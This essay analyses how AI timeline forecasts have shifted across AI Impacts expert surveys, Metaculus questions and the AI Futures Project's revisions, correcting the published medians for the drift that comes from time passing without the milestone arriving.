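Applying the formula to the combined curve instead gives a new median 43 years away. This treats the optimist's and the sceptic's forecasts as rival theories, and ten years without AI are strong evidence against the optimist's. A reader deciding whom to believe should probably reason this way. But a survey team gives the optimist the same weight in every survey, so the next survey will show the smaller of the two shifts unless the optimist loses confidence.

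The difference is large for the real 2023 curve, whose tail includes many sceptics. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. If HLMI has not arrived by 2031, the formula moves the median to the year when the old curve reaches 60%. Drawing a straight line between the last two points gives 2068, while using a logarithmic time scale gives about 2060. Eight years without HLMI would therefore move the median 13 to 21 years later. The simpler corrections, which move the date by half a year to one year for each year that passes, seem safer for predicting the next survey's results.

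### The AI Impacts dates, corrected

The next table applies those two corrections to each round, starting from the one before it.

| Round | Published 50% date for HLMI | Date expected without news | Earlier than expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 2064–2067 | 4–7 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | about 2061 | about 14 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | about 2048 | about 6 years |

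The date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, but with the correction, AI researchers' timelines had already become somewhat shorter by 2022. This comparison also has the fewest other problems. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all of the questions were identical to those of 2016, and both rounds went to authors at the same two conferences.

Another survey also gives some support to the starting point of 2061. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked other experts a nearly identical question, and their median dates were 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI researchers. Grace and colleagues give 2057 as the comparable figure from their own data.

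The fall between 2022 and 2023 is too large for the choice of question form to explain. Grace and colleagues note that even the fixed-years questions gave 34 years in 2023, fewer than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

Respondents' forecasts seem to have changed on when HLMI will come, but not on what will follow it. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans by then. If the 2023 survey had merely attracted more people who believe bold claims about AI, these answers would probably have risen too.

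The 2042 date is less reliable because it comes from press coverage. Portfolio reports that the team invited authors from the same six venues as in 2023, but it doesn't give the wording of the no-disruption condition or explain how the team combined the answers. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* confirms when the survey took place but gives no date for HLMI. Small changes to the team's code and data cleaning once moved the 2022 survey's date by one year, so similar changes could explain a small part of the latest five-year drop.

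Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, also rose, from 5% among the 2023 respondents to 10% among those of 2024. This may reflect a change of mind about AI in general or a somewhat different group of respondents.

### How much more likely did HLMI become?

The change in forecasts since 2016 looks dramatic when measured in years, but smaller when measured in probabilities. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. With no news except that HLMI had not yet arrived, that chance should have fallen to about 45% by 2023. The 2023 curve gives between 57% and 61% for the same date, depending on how one draws it between its 50% and 80% points. So the news of those seven years raised the probability by roughly 11 to 17 percentage points.

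Both descriptions are correct. The curve is fairly flat around its middle, so a modest rise in probability moves the median by many years. The change in probability matters to someone planning for 2061, but someone who has to choose a year by which to be ready may care more about the change in the date.

The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. It moved two years later between 2016 and 2023, even though the median moved 14 years earlier. Years passing without HLMI push early dates back the most. If HLMI was equally likely in each year from 2016 to 2106, and it had not arrived by 2023, the 10% date would have moved to 2031. The 2023 round's date was four years earlier than that, so researchers had also come to think HLMI was more likely in the near future.

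### Thirteen years, 48 years and one year

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, only fourteen months apart, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The dates for 32 narrower tasks included in both rounds moved earlier by an average of one year. How much researchers' timelines shortened therefore depends on which question is used to measure the change.

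The fall in FAOL is the least impressive of the three, despite its size. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date had moved later, from 2136 to 2164, while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. A constant hazard rate explains only six of those 28 years. More than half of the later fall therefore reversed this earlier rise, and the 2022 figure may well have been unusually high. Still, Grace and colleagues found that chance alone was unlikely to produce the fall. They report a p-value of 0.0052 for the people who answered in years, which means that if opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 surveys.

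FAOL dates also change a lot between surveys because the curve is so flat that a small change in probability moves the date by many years. In the 2022 round, researchers gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2164. The 2023 curve gives between 52% and 56% for the same year. For HLMI, the chance by 2060 rose from 50% to between 56% and 60%. So although the FAOL date fell by 48 years, its probability probably changed less than HLMI's.

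A single change of opinion can explain the shift in both the HLMI and FAOL dates: in 2023, researchers may have expected AI to make the remaining progress 1.5 times as fast as they had expected in 2022. In the 2022 round, HLMI was 38 years away. Subtracting the fourteen months that had passed and dividing by 1.5 puts it 24.5 years away in October 2023, which gives 2048. The same calculation gives 2117 for FAOL. The published dates are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

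The task forecasts fit the same speed-up less well. It would bring the date forward by about 2.3 years for a task that was eight years away in 2022, and by about one year for a task four years away. All but a few of the survey's tasks had 50% dates within ten years, so the average fall of one year is somewhat low unless most of them were already very close. The survey also kept every task from 2016, including those that AI had arguably mastered, whose dates could hardly fall any further.

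Fourteen months of drift matter more for these tasks than for HLMI. A task with a constant hazard rate should have moved 1.2 years later if researchers had learned nothing about it, so an average fall of one year amounts to a change of about 2.2 years. It also means that some of the 11 tasks that moved later may not represent any loss of confidence. The other 21 moved earlier. (Grace and colleagues give the average a standard error of 0.18 years. Dividing their standard deviation of 2.0 by the square root of 32 gives 0.35, but the fall is distinguishable from zero with either figure.)

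OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which may have made researchers more confident about HLMI than about the tasks on the list. A system that does many things passably might change a researcher's opinion about general ability more than about when a robot will fold laundry. That is a guess, though. Mood may also affect forecasts for distant events more, because nobody can check a forecast for 2047 soon, whereas a researcher who predicts laundry-folding by 2026 may have to admit being wrong.

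### Metaculus moved later

Metaculus users give a much earlier date for "weakly general AI", which is a much easier milestone. Their median was April 2027 in August 2025 and August 2028 in July 2026. The date moved 16 months later in 11 months, while AI systems were improving quickly.

Between five and eleven months of the 16-month shift may be drift, meaning that the median moved later only because time passed and nobody had built a qualifying system. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away, in April 2027. By July 2026, a constant hazard rate would have moved it to March 2028, and equal probability for each month would have moved it to about September 2027.

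A slightly longer tail would account for the rest. Suppose that in August 2025 Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 30% chance of arriving by July 2026 and a 65% chance by August 2028, which would be an ordinary forecast. After 11 months without the event, the median of that same forecast would be August 2028. Without the full August 2025 distribution, nobody can tell from the two medians whether users became more pessimistic.

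Drift matters more when the forecast date is near. Eleven months make little difference when comparing dates in the 2040s, but here they are more than half of the original wait.

For the harder question about the first general AI system, the median in July 2026 was October 2032. Convergence Analysis recorded 2031 for AGI in February 2024, apparently from the same question. If there had been no news in between, the 2031 date should have moved to between 2032 and 2034. October 2032 is near the early end of that range, so forecasters had become, if anything, slightly more optimistic, even though the published date moved later.

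Over a longer period, timelines have clearly become shorter. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for both weaker and stronger versions of AGI fell from 50 years away to five, even where the criteria include robotics. Drift can't explain this fall, because it only makes dates later.

These questions resolve when a system passes particular tests, so AI can improve enormously while a question stays open because one awkward test remains unpassed or nobody bothers to run it. A forecaster who expects such a delay has to give a later date, even if they don't think AI is progressing more slowly. The group of forecasters whose predictions make up the median also changes, since anyone can join or stop updating.

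### Kokotajlo and Lifland change their minds

Unlike survey respondents, the AI Futures Project publishes the reasons for its revisions. In 2025 its forecasters changed their predictions to later dates, and in 2026 to earlier ones. Only some of these changes were due to new facts about AI.

The first change was small. Astral Codex Ten reports that between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. Less than a year passed between the two forecasts, so a constant hazard rate (the same yearly chance of an explosion, as long as one hasn't happened) would produce most of that shift.

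The next change was much larger. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. About nine months had passed, so drift explains at most that much of each change.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The group attributes a significant part of the difference to a less optimistic assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research before coding is fully automated. That part of the difference comes from a changed view of how progress works and doesn't imply that AI improved more slowly than expected during 2025.

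In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for Japanese software developers, 一色 instead attributes the delay to the new model taking account of power shortages, slow data centre construction and limited chip supply. These constraints may well contribute, but the group's summary emphasises the research speed-up. A reader of the article would conclude that the outlook for electricity had worsened, when the main change was in an assumption about software research.

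Some actual evidence also pointed to later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, says that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. So the shift to later dates in 2025 was partly real, and it wasn't limited to the AI Futures Project.

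The dates on the model's website could also change without anybody revising a forecast. According to Longterm Wiki, the site switched its default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. A visitor who looked before and after the switch without noticing whose settings were on display would have thought timelines had become shorter.

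### The reasons for the April 2026 revision

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The model relies heavily on "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The AI Futures Project lists four reasons for the revision:

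| Reason given | What changed |
|---|---|
| A new version of METR's time-horizon measurements | The measurement |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The evidence |
| Time horizons double every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), not every 5.5 | Partly the evidence, partly the measurement and its analysis |
| An Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year, not three (Kokotajlo only) | The requirement |

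The third reason combines three kinds of evidence: new models that continued the fast trend, the steeper trend in METR's new version, and the group's further analysis of old data. METR's improved measurements only showed the forecasters that AI systems had already been improving faster than they had thought.

How much of the change came from the lower requirement? Cutting it to a third removes 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total of roughly eighteen. The faster doubling time has a larger effect if many doublings remain. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. (This arithmetic leaves out the model's assumption that AI will itself speed up the research.)

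Lifland's revision is a better check, because the group mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo, yet Lifland's date moved by at least as much. New data and a faster measured trend were evidently enough to shorten a forecast by a year and a half without any change in the requirement. Even Kokotajlo was responding to something he had seen, since he lowered his requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

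The group also cites evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. The group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in 2028. It also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting even earlier dates. These are not independent confirmations, because better coding ability both lengthens time horizons and increases subscription sales.

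### Back to 2027

The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the modelling and the evidence behind it but made the dates only slightly shorter. In principle this is encouraging, because a forecast that changes little under a new method depends less on the method. But at around this time the group also began to assume that progress would be as fast as technically feasible. That assumption makes dates earlier, so the slight shortening may not reflect a change of opinion.

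The November 2026 update was bolder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It followed a METR report from inside Anthropic that also led several other forecasters to revise their timelines. Mowshowitz disagrees with the group and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, so the group's own figure is presumably above 50%.

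He also thinks that forecasters should have updated when Anthropic and OpenAI described their internal pace of development, which the companies had been doing for months. This objection applies to most revisions of this kind. If he is right, the date of a revision shows when forecasters noticed the evidence rather than when it appeared. A chart of their medians would then show a sudden jump in November, even though the evidence appeared in the spring and summer.

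The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and this condition matters a great deal. Suppose the group sees a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past the end of the year. The unconditional chance is then 42%, so the milestone would go from likely to unlikely without any disagreement about the technology. A 30% chance of a slowdown isn't outlandish after a year in which AI companies paused some of their training.

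In April 2025 Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2028, and in November 2026 the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. These events are related but different, and the condition on the second forecast probably makes it look earlier, so it is too simple to say that the group has returned to its original forecast. Still, the expected wait fell from about three years to about one, whereas a constant hazard rate would have left it unchanged.

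### How much of the shortening is real?

The fall in the HLMI date since 2016 is the hardest movement to explain away. The biggest difference between groups in the 2016 survey was between regions. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If everyone who answered in 2024 had studied in Asia and held the same opinions as the Asian group of 2016, the 2024 date would have been between 2050 and 2054, allowing for drift. The published date of 2042 is 8 to 12 years earlier than that, and any plausible change in the sample would be far less extreme.

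Most of the shortening happened after 2019, when the small group that Zhang and colleagues traced gave later dates than it had in 2016. The forecasts did fall between 2022 and 2023, but expecting progress to be 50% faster would be enough to produce both the 13-year and 48-year drops, so they don't necessarily mean that researchers had overturned their view of the future.

The long fall in the Metaculus forecast from 50 years to five reflects a change of opinion, but the recent move to later dates may not. Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines in 2025 largely because of a new assumption, with some support from events. Their shortening in April 2026 rests on better evidence, because it followed measurements of new systems and Lifland moved his date earlier without lowering his requirement. The size of the shortening in November is harder to measure until somebody estimates the probability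 of the slowdown that the forecast leaves out.

Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between surveys, prediction platforms and computer models as stronger evidence than any one of them alone, because they consider the methods independent. This seems a bit generous, since the people behind all three read the same announcements, use the same AI systems and often know each other's forecasts. Their agreement is good evidence that expert opinion has moved towards earlier dates, but much weaker evidence that those dates are right.
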